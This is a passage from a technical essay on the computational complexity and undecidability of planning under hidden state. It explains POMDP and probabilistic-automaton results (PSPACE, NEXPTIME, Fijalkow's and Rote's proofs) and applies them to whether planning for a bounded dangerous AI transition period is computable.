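A problem can have a huge number of plans and still be easy to solve. If the evening signal revealed the hiker's exact location, there would still be 2^1023 ways to assign actions to histories. But only the current location and the day would matter, so backward induction would find the best plan with about twenty comparisons, one for each location on each day. Proving that a problem is hard requires showing that it can represent other hard problems.

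Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete even when the horizon is limited to fewer steps than the model has states. A logic game shows where the difficulty comes from. Two players take turns making variables true or false, and the first player wins if every condition on a list holds at the end. Each condition gives a value for each of several variables and holds if at least one of them has its given value. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

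The game becomes a planning problem if the planner takes the first player's role and coin tosses replace the second player. The model starts with one condition drawn at random from the list. The state records which condition it is, which variable comes next, and whether the condition has been met. The planner sees the coin tosses but not the condition, so success is certain only if the planner's choices meet every condition on the list after every sequence of tosses. This is possible exactly when the first player can always win the game. The model is small, and its horizon is the number of variables.

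For example, suppose a coin toss sets x, and then the planner sets y. One condition requires at least one of x and y to be true, and the other requires at least one to be false. The planner can't see which condition chance has selected, so it must satisfy both by giving y the opposite value to x. If it knew that chance had selected the first, it could simply make y true. With hundreds of variables and conditions, the planner may need a different response to each of exponentially many histories.

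The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can work through the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory. The known exact methods can still take exponential time. Limiting the length of the policy makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE whose problems roughly involve guessing a plan and then calculating its probability of success. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems either.

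### Compact descriptions

Modellers usually describe a system by its features instead of listing every state. Thirty yes/no features already give more than a billion states. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) uses the example of building a sand castle. The two features are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, so there are four states. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. A plan that digs twice and then builds once succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 43.75%, while one that keeps trying until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1.

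If the planner sees the state and the model describes it by features, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete in general, and PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only polynomially many steps. A short deadline therefore reduces the complexity here, but the problem is still expected to be intractable.

The general problem can represent another game about logic, which Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* uses in a hardness proof. Two players take turns changing their own variables, and whoever first makes a formula true wins. Players can change a variable back and forth, so the game can go through exponentially many positions unless there is a polynomial limit on the number of moves.

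In some cases, the best plan is too long to write down in a reasonable time. Littman and colleagues note that the only plans that succeed with the required probability may be exponentially long. *Complexity of Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) mentions incomplete information and very compact problem descriptions as reasons why computing an optimal policy in polynomial time can be provably impossible.

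### Several decision-makers

Planning is harder still when several decision-makers share a goal but observe different things. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more decision-makers, even when there are fewer steps than states, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. If EXPTIME and NEXPTIME differ, as theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

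Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board. Rules specify which types of tile may be next to each other, and the puzzle is to decide whether the whole board can be filled without breaking them. To turn this into a planning problem, two squares are chosen at random, and each of two people learns the position of one. Each person must name a type of tile for their square without knowing the other's square. They fail if they have the same square and name different tiles, or if they have neighbouring squares and their tiles break the rules. They can be certain of success only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole board.

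In an earlier version of the paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the squares' positions one binary digit at a time. For a board 1,024 squares wide, this takes 40 steps, but a joint plan has to cover more than a million squares. The later paper shows that the problem remains NEXPTIME-complete even if the two people's observations together always reveal the current state. If one person saw both sets of observations and made all the decisions, that version would be an ordinary problem with a visible state, which is in P.

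Companies and governments preparing for advanced AI also have different information, and they may disagree about their goals. This theorem applies even when everyone shares the same goals.

### Games with and without a limit on moves

Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, found a similar pattern in games. They designed a family of games in which a move reverses an arrow in a network, subject to rules about how many arrows must point into each junction. By changing the number of players, the information they have and the limit on moves, they obtained a complete problem for each class in this table:

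| Length of the game | No player | One player | Two players | Teams with hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | P | NP | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Unbounded | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME | Undecidable |

A game is "bounded" if the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board. In Demaine and Hearn's bounded games, players can reverse each arrow only once. Many familiar games have a similar natural limit because every move uses something up. Each jump in peg solitaire, a one-player game, removes a peg, and each turn in Hex, a two-player game, fills a space. Sliding-block puzzles have no such limit because the player can always slide a block back, and the shortest solution may take exponentially many moves. Chess, draughts and Go under Japanese rules are EXPTIME-complete when generalised to boards of any size.

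A game with no player is a simulation, such as the Game of Life, in which fixed rules determine each new pattern of cells from the last. Predicting what happens is in P if the number of steps is limited, but PSPACE-complete on a finite grid with no time limit.

The two-player column has the same classes as planning with a visible state and a compact description. This makes sense because a board compactly describes a vast number of positions, and chance can replace the second player. The teams column matches Bernstein and colleagues' result for a fixed horizon. Its undecidable entry is surprising because a finite board has only finitely many positions, so one must eventually recur. Demaine and Hearn explain that the players do not know when a position has recurred and may need to remember the entire history of the game.

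A limit on moves lowers the complexity in every column. This is consistent with the result of Balaji and colleagues because their horizon, unlike the limit in the table, can be exponentially large compared with the description.

Researchers still use these games to classify others. In *Hive*, players try to surround the opponent's queen and can move pieces already in play. *Saving the Queen is hard* (2026) uses the unbounded two-player game to show that Hive is EXPTIME-complete. In Arc Kayles, players take turns removing parts of a network, so the game must end. *Misère Partizan Arc Kayles is PSPACE-complete, even on Planar Graphs* (2025) uses the bounded two-player game to classify a version in which the players have different moves available and whoever moves last loses.

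### Easy cases of hard problems

These results describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with problem size, not how long any particular problem takes to solve. The three-day search for the hiker belongs to a PSPACE-complete class, but a few lines of arithmetic solve it. Completeness also does not rule out a method that quickly solves most of the problems people face in practice.

Whether such a method exists depends on the structure of the problem. Boutilier and colleagues describe algorithms that exploit regularities in how features, actions and rewards are related. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies special classes of problems with several decision-makers, whose complexity ranges from NEXPTIME down to P. It also gives two algorithms that find optimal plans in polynomial time for some problems in which the group must reach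 a goal.

Planning can be fast even when the number of steps, H, is very large. In *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to log(H)*, Tseng gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of digits in H rather than with H itself. It finds approximate solutions when later rewards are discounted, and exact ones under an additional stability assumption. Tseng obtains similar results without discounting if every policy that does not depend on the time step eventually ends the process.

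The example with Fast, Careful and Stall satisfies this last condition if safety and catastrophe both count as endings, and its best plan keeps the same simple form no matter how far away the deadline is. The traveller's problem does not satisfy it, because she can go back and forth between home and town forever, and her best move keeps changing as the deadline moves further away.

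## What happens when the state is hidden and there is no deadline?

When the state is hidden and there is no deadline, there are infinitely many plans, so a computer cannot find the best one by trying them all. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP, goal and threshold, whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above the threshold.

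The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), which Blee-Goldman cited, extends the result to a broad class of problems in which the decision-maker has only probabilistic information about the state and acts over an infinite or indefinite horizon. It also answers a question about infinite-horizon POMDPs that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis raised in 1987.

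A planner can calculate the best probability of reaching the goal within one step, then within two, and so on. If some policy beats the threshold, this calculation will show it after finitely many rounds. If no policy does, the calculation goes on forever, and even after a million rounds the planner may not know whether more rounds would change the answer. The theorem means that no algorithm can recognise every case in which no policy beats the threshold.

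### Planning without any signals

The proof begins with the *probabilistic automaton*, a model that Rabin (1963) introduced in *Probabilistic Automata* to study devices whose parts can fail at random, such as electronic circuits. It has finitely many states and reads a list of inputs one at a time. The current state and input determine the probability of each possible next state. Some states count as accepting, and the *acceptance probability* of a list is the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state after reading the whole list.

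As Fijalkow (2017) points out in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, a probabilistic automaton is a POMDP in which the controller receives no signals. The automaton's inputs are the controller's actions, and the goal is to reach an accepting state. Since the controller observes nothing along the way, a policy is just a list of actions written in advance. An algorithm that handled every POMDP would also have to handle these blind ones, so proving the blind case undecidable is enough to prove the general case undecidable.

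In a blind problem, we want to know whether any list has an acceptance probability above a given threshold. Researchers call this the *emptiness problem*, because it amounts to deciding whether the set of such lists is empty. They usually credit a 1971 book by Azaria Paz with the proof that the problem is undecidable. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces the proof to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, whom Paz had acknowledged. Condon and Lipton (1989), in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, found an independent proof that also rules out approximation. Madani and colleagues later used their proof for planning.

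Fijalkow's proof is shorter. It first turns an undecidable puzzle into a question about acceptance probabilities, then magnifies a tiny difference between those probabilities into a large one.

### A puzzle about matching tiles

The puzzle is *Post's correspondence problem*. The player has a few types of tile, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom, and may use each type as often as they like. The aim is to lay a row of tiles in which the whole top string matches the whole bottom string. If tile A has 101 above 1, and tile B has 1 above 011, then A followed by B solves the puzzle, because both strings are 1011.

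No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. For any computer program, one can design tiles that match only if the row spells out a complete run of the program, from start to halt. An algorithm for the puzzle would therefore also solve the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that for all programs.

To translate the puzzle, Fijalkow uses an automaton that reads a string digit by digit and tosses a fair coin at each one. If the coin lands heads, the automaton makes its final decision, accepting if the digit is 1 and rejecting if it is 0. If the coin lands tails, it moves to the next digit, or rejects if there are none left. It accepts 1011 with probability 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875, which is the binary fraction 0.1011. The acceptance probability therefore encodes the whole string, although the automaton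 stores none of it.

Let t be this probability for the top of a row and b the probability for the bottom. A second automaton reads the top half the time. The other half of the time it reads the bottom and reverses the decision. It accepts with probability

p = t/2 + (1 − b)/2,

which is exactly 1/2 when t = b and not otherwise. The strings in this example all end in 1, so equal values mean equal strings. Without that precaution, 0.1 and 0.10 would count as a match. A third automaton runs two independent copies of the second on the same row, and accepts if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. This happens with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when p = 1/2.

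| Row of tiles | Top | Bottom | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.2461 |
| B, A | 1101 | 0111 | 0.6875 | 0.2148 |
| A, A | 101101 | 11 | 0.4766 | 0.2495 |
| A, B | 1011 | 1011 | 0.5 | **0.25** |

Some row therefore reaches a probability of 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so no algorithm can always decide whether such a row exists.

A matching row's probability only equals the threshold, but the emptiness problem requires one *above* it. Rote shows that Fijalkow's argument for this last step is invalid. A method from Nasu and Honda's paper works instead. For rows of a given length, all the probabilities are multiples of some tiny fraction, so a row that does not match falls short of the threshold by at least that fraction. The repaired automaton has an extra chance of accepting that is never larger than this shortfall. This is enough to lift matching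 rows just above the threshold, while all others stay at or below it. Adding a fixed chance of accepting regardless of the row then moves the threshold to 1/2.

### The expanding automaton

So far, a solution to the puzzle may raise the acceptance probability above 1/2 by only a minute amount. A planner might reasonably not care about such a small difference. Fijalkow therefore uses a second construction, the *expanding automaton*, which Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj devised in 2010. It has five states, and its two actions are "check" and "sim", short for "simulate":

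| State | After "check" | After "sim" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | L or R, with probability 1/2 each | Start |
| L | Goal | L with probability x, otherwise Start |
| R | Trap | R with probability 1 − x, otherwise Start |
| Goal or trap | No change | No change |

The planner knows x but never sees the state. Playing "check" twice reaches the goal with probability 1/2, whatever x is. The planner can do better if x is above 1/2, because an automaton in L is then more likely to stay there after each "sim" than one in R. After one "check" and n "sims", the automaton is in L with probability xⁿ/2, in R with probability (1 − x)ⁿ/2, and otherwise back at the start. The next "check" moves it from L to the goal, from R to the trap, or from the start into a new round.

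If the planner keeps repeating such rounds, the process has a constant chance of ending well and a constant chance of ending badly in each one, as with Fast and Careful. The formula a/(a + h) from that example gives the overall probability of success:

xⁿ / (xⁿ + (1 − x)ⁿ).

For x above 1/2, this approaches 1 as n grows. But longer rounds are much less likely to end in a decision, so the planner needs many more of them.

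| x | "Sims" per round (n) | Probability of reaching the goal | Average steps until goal or trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 60% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 96% | about 1,030 |
| 0.51 | 8 | 58% | about 2,280 |
| 0.51 | 80 | 96% | about 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.5 | any number | 50% | increases with n |

At one step per second, 4 × 10²⁵ steps would take tens of millions of times the age of the universe. Unlike the example with Fast and Careful, this problem has no best policy when x is between 1/2 and 1, because the planner can always improve on a policy by making the rounds longer. Fijalkow therefore defines the *value* of an automaton as the highest probability that lists of actions can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The value here is 1, even though every finite list has some chance of failing.

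If x is exactly 1/2, the automaton is equally likely to be in L and R after any number of "sims". The goal can never become more likely than the trap, so the value is 1/2. A tiny change in x can therefore double the value.

### Combining the two constructions

Nothing about the expanding automaton is undecidable so far, since anyone who knows x can compare it with 1/2. The difficulty appears when Fijalkow replaces "sim" with an attempt at the tile puzzle. The planner enters a row of tiles, followed by "end". From L, the new automaton stays in L if the puzzle automaton accepts the row, and goes back to the start if not. From R, it stays in R if the puzzle automaton rejects the row. The probability that the puzzle automaton accepts the row replaces x.

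If the puzzle has a solution, the planner can enter the matching row repeatedly. That row's acceptance probability is above 1/2, so the value is 1. If there is no solution, every row has an acceptance probability of at most 1/2, and the automaton is never more likely to be in L than in R at the end of a round, so the value is at most 1/2 even if the planner uses different rows in different rounds.

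Rote found a small oversight here too. The planner can enter a badly formed sequence that leaves out "end" but still has some chance of reaching the goal. Such a sequence adds equally to the chances of reaching the goal and the trap, so it cannot raise the value above 1/2.

No algorithm can tell whether the puzzle has a solution, so none can always tell a value of 1 from a value of at most 1/2. This holds even if the algorithm may give any answer, or run forever, when the value lies in between.

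The problem remains undecidable even if we ask only whether the value is exactly 1. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) places this question a level above the halting problem in difficulty, so even a hypothetical computer that could tell whether any given program halts could not answer it in every case.

### Why an approximate answer is also out of reach

An algorithm that always estimated the value to within 0.2 would return at least 0.8 when the true value is 1, and at most 0.7 when the true value is at most 1/2. It could therefore solve the tile puzzle, so no such algorithm exists.

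Condon and Lipton's construction widens the gap further. For any small ε, it turns a computer program into an automaton that accepts some list of inputs with probability at least 1 − ε if the program halts, and accepts every list with probability below ε if it never halts. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a smaller maximum error across all problems than always answering "50%", which is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

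The automaton reads what is supposed to be the record of a complete run of a program and has to detect any mistake in it. The program runs on a simple machine with two counters, which can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. The main difficulty is checking that each counter's value is correct from one step to the next, because those values can be larger than anything the automaton can store.

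In Rote's version of the check, the automaton has to compare the number of a's in a string with the number of b's that follow. It uses four fair coins, and for each one it remembers only whether every toss so far has been heads. It tosses the red coin twice for each a, the orange coin twice for each b, and the blue and green coins once each for every letter. If the numbers are equal, it tosses all four coins equally often. With 10 a's and 22 b's, it tosses the red coin 20 times and the blue and green coins 32 times each. The chance that the red coin always lands heads is then 1 in 2²⁰, while the chance that the blue or green coin always lands heads is about 1 in 2³¹, or roughly 2,000 times smaller.

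An unbroken run of heads is therefore strong evidence of a mistake if it comes from the red or orange coin alone. If the numbers are equal, it is just as likely to come from the blue or green coin. Such runs are rare, so the list of inputs has to repeat the record many times before the automaton can decide. The automaton also compares the remainders when the two numbers are divided by 12, to detect differences too small to find reliably with the coins.

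Rote estimates that a correct record of m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) repetitions to reach an acceptance probability of 99%. Even ten steps need about 8 × 10⁶⁰ repetitions. Here too, a very weak advantage becomes nearly certain only because the number of steps has no limit.

The 2003 paper by Madani and colleagues shows that approximation is impossible for objectives without discounting. With a fixed discount factor, rewards far in the future count for so little that the planner can ignore them and still get a good estimate.

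### The two conditions behind the proof

The proof works only if the controller cannot see the state and can prolong the process for as long as they like. In the expanding automaton, removing either condition leaves a very different problem.

If the planner can see the state, it plays "check" in L and reaches the goal. In R, it plays "sim" until the automaton returns to the start, then tries again. This succeeds with probability 1 for every x above 0 and takes 3 + 1/x steps on average. At x = 0.51 that is about five steps, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for a 96% chance of success when the state is hidden. At x = 0.5, seeing the state raises the probability of success from 1/2 to 1.

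A deadline stops the planner from prolonging the process, but the state remains hidden. The problem becomes decidable, though it is PSPACE-complete. The solution also gives only the best chance of success by the deadline, which can be far below the best chance without one.

If the planner must set a deadline before learning x, the deadline can greatly reduce the chance of success, however distant it is. Suppose the deadline is H steps. There are finitely many lists of H actions, and the success probability of each changes continuously with x. At x = 0.5, none of these probabilities is above 1/2. So for some x slightly above 0.5, every list of H actions succeeds less than 51% of the time, although without a deadline the planner could get as close to 100% as desired.

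Choosing H after looking at the problem would work for the expanding automaton, because the planner can tell from x how many steps are needed, but it cannot work for POMDPs in general. If an algorithm could always calculate a sufficiently distant deadline, a planner could approximate the value well by solving the problem up to that deadline. Condon and Lipton's result rules out such an approximation in general.

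This also explains why the method of closing in on the answer from below and above cannot extend to all problems with a hidden state. The lower bounds still approach the true value as the number of steps increases. If a general method could also compute upper bounds that approached it, the planner could stop once the two were close enough. That would be an approximation algorithm, which has already been ruled out.

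### A class of problems

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that answers every question in the class, but each individual question is still decidable. For any particular POMDP, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" correctly answers whether some policy beats the threshold. The difficulty is knowing which program is right, and in many cases a proof or a short calculation can settle that, as with the expanding automaton at x = 0.6.

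Anyone applying the theorem to planning for the future of AI would therefore have to show that the relevant problems form a class rich enough to encode the halting problem. A hidden state and an open-ended horizon are not enough to show this, because algorithms exist for some classes of probabilistic automata that have both features.

A class can be undecidable even if its models are small and similar. Rote proves that the emptiness problem remains undecidable for a fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 inputs, where only the probabilities of the initial states vary. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024) also studies restrictions of this kind. In planning terms, even when everyone knows how the world works and which actions are available, no algorithm gives the right answer for every initial belief about the current state. The problem is decidable,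 however, for automata with only two states.

*Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) shows that it remains undecidable whether the value is 1 even if the automaton has only one probabilistic transition.

The theorem also assumes that the planner knows the model exactly, including every transition probability, so the obstacle is computational. Real planners usually have to estimate these probabilities, which is a separate difficulty. If x in the expanding automaton is known only to be between 0.49 and 0.51, the automaton's value could be 1/2 or 1, and no amount of computation will show which. A deadline helps with this because, for any fixed number of steps, the best probability of success changes continuously with x, so a small enough error in x makes little difference to the answer.

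## When does knowing that the period will be short help?

Blee-Goldman argued that expecting a dangerous period to last ten years leaves the planning problem in the same undecidable class. He is right if the ten years are a forecast of how long the period will last when the planner acts as people expect. But if they are a limit on the period's average length under every policy the planner could choose, the planner can calculate the best chance of success as precisely as desired.

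### A forecast of likely behaviour

Fijalkow's construction produces problems in which the best chance of success is either 1 or at most 1/2, and no algorithm can always tell which. Suppose we add an action called "settle" to such a problem, which the planner can take only at the start. If the planner settles, the period ends with probability 0.1 each year and is equally likely to end in safety or catastrophe. If everyone expects the planner to settle, they will correctly forecast that the period will last ten years on average.

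This forecast does not help anyone find the best policy. Settling succeeds half the time, so the best chance of success in the enlarged problem is 1 if it was 1 in the original problem, and exactly 1/2 otherwise. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would also solve the original problem, which no algorithm can do. Blee-Goldman is therefore right if "ten years" is read this way.

### A limit under every policy

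Now suppose that the period lasts at most B years on average under every policy, including policies designed to prolong it. The state may be hidden, and the planner may still influence when and how the period ends. The following argument is a new derivation, not a published theorem, and it uses only Markov's inequality. If a nonnegative quantity averages at most B, the probability that it exceeds N is at most B/N. For example, if more than 1% of periods lasted over 1,000 years, those periods alone would push the average above ten years.

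Assume for now that the planner makes one decision a year. Write V_N for the best chance of reaching safety within N years, and V* for the best chance of ever reaching it. Then

V_N ≤ V* ≤ V_N + B/N.

The left-hand inequality holds because reaching safety within N years is one way of reaching it. The right-hand one holds because any policy can succeed either within N years, with probability at most V_N, or later. It can succeed later only if the period lasts beyond N years, which has probability at most B/N.

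The planner can calculate V_N by backward induction over possible beliefs about the state, and so can compute V* to any precision. With B = 10, a margin of one percentage point requires N = 1,000 years, a hundred times the average length of the period.

A stronger assumption shortens this horizon considerably. If the period always has at least a 1/2 chance of ending in the next decade, whatever has happened so far, the chance that it lasts more than seven decades is at most 1/2⁷, or 0.8%, so seventy years are enough. If we know only that the average *remaining* length is never more than ten years, then by Markov's inequality the period always has at least a 1/2 chance of ending in the next twenty years, so 140 years are enough.

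The planner can also use these calculations to answer most yes/no questions, such as whether some policy succeeds with a probability above 0.7. V_N eventually exceeds 0.7 if V* does, as in any POMDP. The bound also lets the planner recognise a V* below 0.7, because V_N + B/N then eventually falls below 0.7. The calculation might go on forever only if V* is exactly 0.7.

Exact ties may therefore remain undecided even when approximation is possible. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, which covers problems where the planner receives no signals and maximises the average reward per step. For models in which the effect of the starting state fades over time, an algorithm can approximate the best average, but no algorithm can always decide whether that average exceeds a given threshold. A model with both lasting safety and lasting catastrophe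 is outside this class, because the effect of entering one or the other never fades.

### What the limit has to cover

Theories of problems with endogenous termination usually assume something weaker than a time limit that holds under every policy. *On partially observed stochastic shortest path problems* (Patek, 2001) makes much the same assumptions for a hidden state as Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis made for a visible one, including that some policy is sure to end the process. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) defines a proper policy as one that ends the process within a finite expected number of steps, and extends the idea to models with infinitely many states. This matters here because a planner with a hidden state can hold infinitely many beliefs. But the existence of one proper policy, like the option to settle, does not limit how long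 other policies take.

In a model with finitely many states, a simple way to look for a limit under every policy is to compute the longest average duration when the state is visible. This duration is a valid B for the same problem with a hidden state, because someone who sees the state can prolong the period at least as much as someone who does not. Linear programming can find it in polynomial time. In the original example with Fast, Careful and Stall, it is 1,000 years, the result of choosing Stall every year.

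The limit does not have to cover policies that perform badly. If policies lasting at most B years on average can get as close as desired to the best chance of success, the argument above works for those policies, and slower ones do not change the result. So "the period will be short if we handle it well" could be enough to make the problem computable. But someone who says this has to show that more patience would not achieve much more. In the expanding automaton with x just above 1/2, success depends on patience.

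### A danger that nobody can avoid

A small yearly risk of catastrophe can take the place of a deadline. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is at least 0.1% in every year of the dangerous period, whatever the planner does. The chance that the period lasts more than N years is then at most 0.999^N, which falls below 1% after about 4,600 years. A plan optimized for that many years therefore comes within one percentage point of the best possible chance of success. The risk works like a discount factor, because it makes very late successes too unlikely to matter.

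Each year, the original Stall carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and Fast and Careful are even more likely to end the period, so the 4,600-year horizon applies to that example. This horizon is far longer than necessary, since a 58-year plan already comes within one percentage point of the true answer of 96%, but the planner cannot know this from the hazard alone.

A hazard makes the best chance of success easier to calculate partly by lowering it. Suppose every step of the expanding automaton also carries a 0.1% risk of falling into the trap. At x = 0.6, rounds of eight "sims" succeed 47% of the time, down from 96% without the hazard. The best rounds of equal length now have four "sims" and succeed 78% of the time. At x = 0.51, the best such rounds have two "sims" and succeed 51% of the time, whereas without the hazard the planner could get as close to 100% as desired. The sudden jump in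 value just above x = 0.5 disappears because exploiting a tiny advantage takes many steps, and each step now risks the trap.

Planning with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete even for short horizons, so none of this makes it tractable. A smaller hazard also requires a longer horizon. If the only unavoidable hazard were a natural disaster with a one-in-a-million chance each year, the same precision would require a horizon of about 4.6 million years.

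### Waiting without risk

If the planner can stall without risk, the period can last forever and no finite B exists. V_N still rises towards V* as the horizon grows, but the planner no longer has a general way to tell how close V_N is to V*. The expanding automaton allows stalling without risk, since "sim" at the start changes nothing.

This difficulty applies to reaching safety, not to avoiding catastrophe. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of avoiding a set of bad states forever in any POMDP. If the period is certain to end in either safety or catastrophe, avoiding catastrophe forever is the same as reaching safety, so the algorithm also approximates the best chance of reaching safety. If the planner can wait forever without risk, the best chance of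 avoiding catastrophe is 100%, whatever the best chance of reaching safety.

The bound still holds if the supply of risk-free delay is limited. Suppose the planner can freeze the world for at most fifty years in total, and the rest of the period lasts at most ten years on average under every policy. The whole period then lasts at most sixty years on average, so the bound holds with B = 60.

Johnston's suggestion that a short transition is no harder than a finite-horizon problem is therefore roughly right if nobody can postpone the ending indefinitely, or if doing so would not noticeably improve the outcome. The finite horizon has to be much longer than the transition is expected to last, and it gives a close approximation, not an exact answer. Blee-Goldman is right if the ten years are only a forecast, or if safe and unlimited delay is possible and might be worthwhile. But his conditions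 for an easier problem, that people's actions do not affect the ending and that they can observe the state, are stricter than computability requires. The bound holds even if actions affect the ending and the state is hidden.

### Making delay expensive

Giving each step a positive cost discourages endless delay when the state is visible, and it also helps when the state is hidden. Chatterjee and colleagues study problems in which every step before the target costs at least 1 and some policy reaches the target with probability 1. They show that an algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost by solving finite-horizon problems.

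Markov's inequality explains why this is possible. Suppose that whenever certain arrival is still possible, some policy can reach the target at an expected cost of at most U. Let T_k be the lowest expected cost over the first k steps, using only actions that keep certain arrival possible. Since every step costs at least 1 and T_k is at most U, a policy that achieves T_k has at most a U/k chance of not having reached the target after k steps. If it hasn't, the planner can switch to a policy that finishes at an expected further cost of at most U. The lowest expected total cost therefore lies between T_k and T_k + U²/k, and the gap shrinks as k grows.

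U can be very large even in a small model. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example using loops with prime lengths. Suppose the loops have 2, 3 and 5 positions. The process enters one at random, and the planner cannot see which. At each step, it moves one position along the loop with probability 1/2, and otherwise returns to the start, which the planner can see. The planner can try to leave from the last position of a loop, which works half the time and otherwise leads back to the start. Trying to leave from any other position leads to a trap.

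To be certain of avoiding the trap, the planner must wait until all three loops would be at their last position, which first happens after 29 moves without a return to the start. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability 1/2³⁰, and reaching the target takes about three billion steps on average. Adding a loop of 7 positions raises this to about 5 × 10⁶³ steps. In general, the lowest expected number of steps can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the model, so a plan that is certain to reach the target can take too long to be practical.

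The method works only if delay has a positive cost. If some steps have negative costs, even approximating the lowest cost is undecidable. In the proof by Chatterjee and colleagues, the planner enters lists of inputs into a probabilistic automaton, with a cost of −1 for each accepted list and 1 for each rejected list. If some list has an acceptance probability above 1/2, the planner can make the expected cost as low as it likes by repeating that list. Otherwise, the best choice is to leave at once, at a cost of 1. The planner can always reach the goal by leaving after it finishes a list, so being able to reach the goal with certainty is not enough to make the problem solvable.

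### Signals that reveal enough

Some problems can be solved even though the planner can delay without penalty. Fijalkow and colleagues introduce *posterior-deterministic* POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the resulting signal together determine the next state. Once the planner learns the state, it therefore knows every later state, and the number of states that seem possible never grows. They prove that, for this class, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching the goal to any precision. The algorithm works forward from the initial belief and keeps lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to converge.

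A well-known example has two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. The player can listen before opening a door. Suppose each sound indicates the correct door 85% of the time. If the player has heard the tiger two more times on the left than on the right, the probability that it is on the left is about 97%. The player may listen forever, but the tiger doesn't move, so evidence about its position never goes out of date.

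The same class includes problems in which the planner sees the current state but does not know which of several models of the world is correct. For example, the planner might see that the dangerous period is continuing but not know whether Fast carries a 2% or a 10% annual risk of catastrophe. If the correct model never changes and the planner starts with a probability for each model, an algorithm can approximate the best chance of success. The expanding automaton does not belong to this class, because "sim" may move it from L to the start without any signal.

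*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) studies *weakly revealing* POMDPs, in which the planner is certain to learn the exact state infinitely often under every policy. One example is a system that keeps resetting itself and gives a visible signal whenever it does. The paper shows that, for aims such as visiting a state infinitely often or avoiding it from some point onwards, deciding whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete. The planner needs to remember only which states are possible, not how likely each one is. For POMDPs in general, some of these questions are undecidable.

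*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) cites a related result that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a goal in revealing POMDPs. But the wait for a revelation may be long. Belly and colleagues give an example with n + 2 states in which no revelation can occur in fewer than 2ⁿ − 1 steps, or 1,023 steps with twelve states.

A constant delay in seeing the state is a much smaller obstacle because, as Fijalkow and colleagues point out, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with more states. For example, if a planner learns each year what the state was a year earlier, the enlarged state consists of that old state and the action taken since.

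### Policies with little memory

A planner can also simplify the problem by considering only policies that a small device could carry out. Such a policy has a fixed number of memory states, and chooses its next action from the current memory state and the latest signal, possibly at random. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, compare the difficulty of three questions with and without this restriction:

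| Can a policy reach the goal | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| with at least a given probability? | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

ETR stands for the *existential theory of the reals*, the problem of deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. An algorithm can solve this problem, so every question in the right-hand column is decidable.

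Reaching a goal with certainty is a different problem from reaching it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, as Asadi and colleagues show with an example in which the planner receives no signals. In a version with even odds, each "wait" moves the process from an unready state to a ready one with probability 1/2. "Commit" leads to the goal from the ready state and to a trap from the unready one. After n waits, committing succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so another wait always improves the odds, but a planner that waits forever never reaches the goal. A policy without memory can do almost as well by committing with a very small probability at each step.

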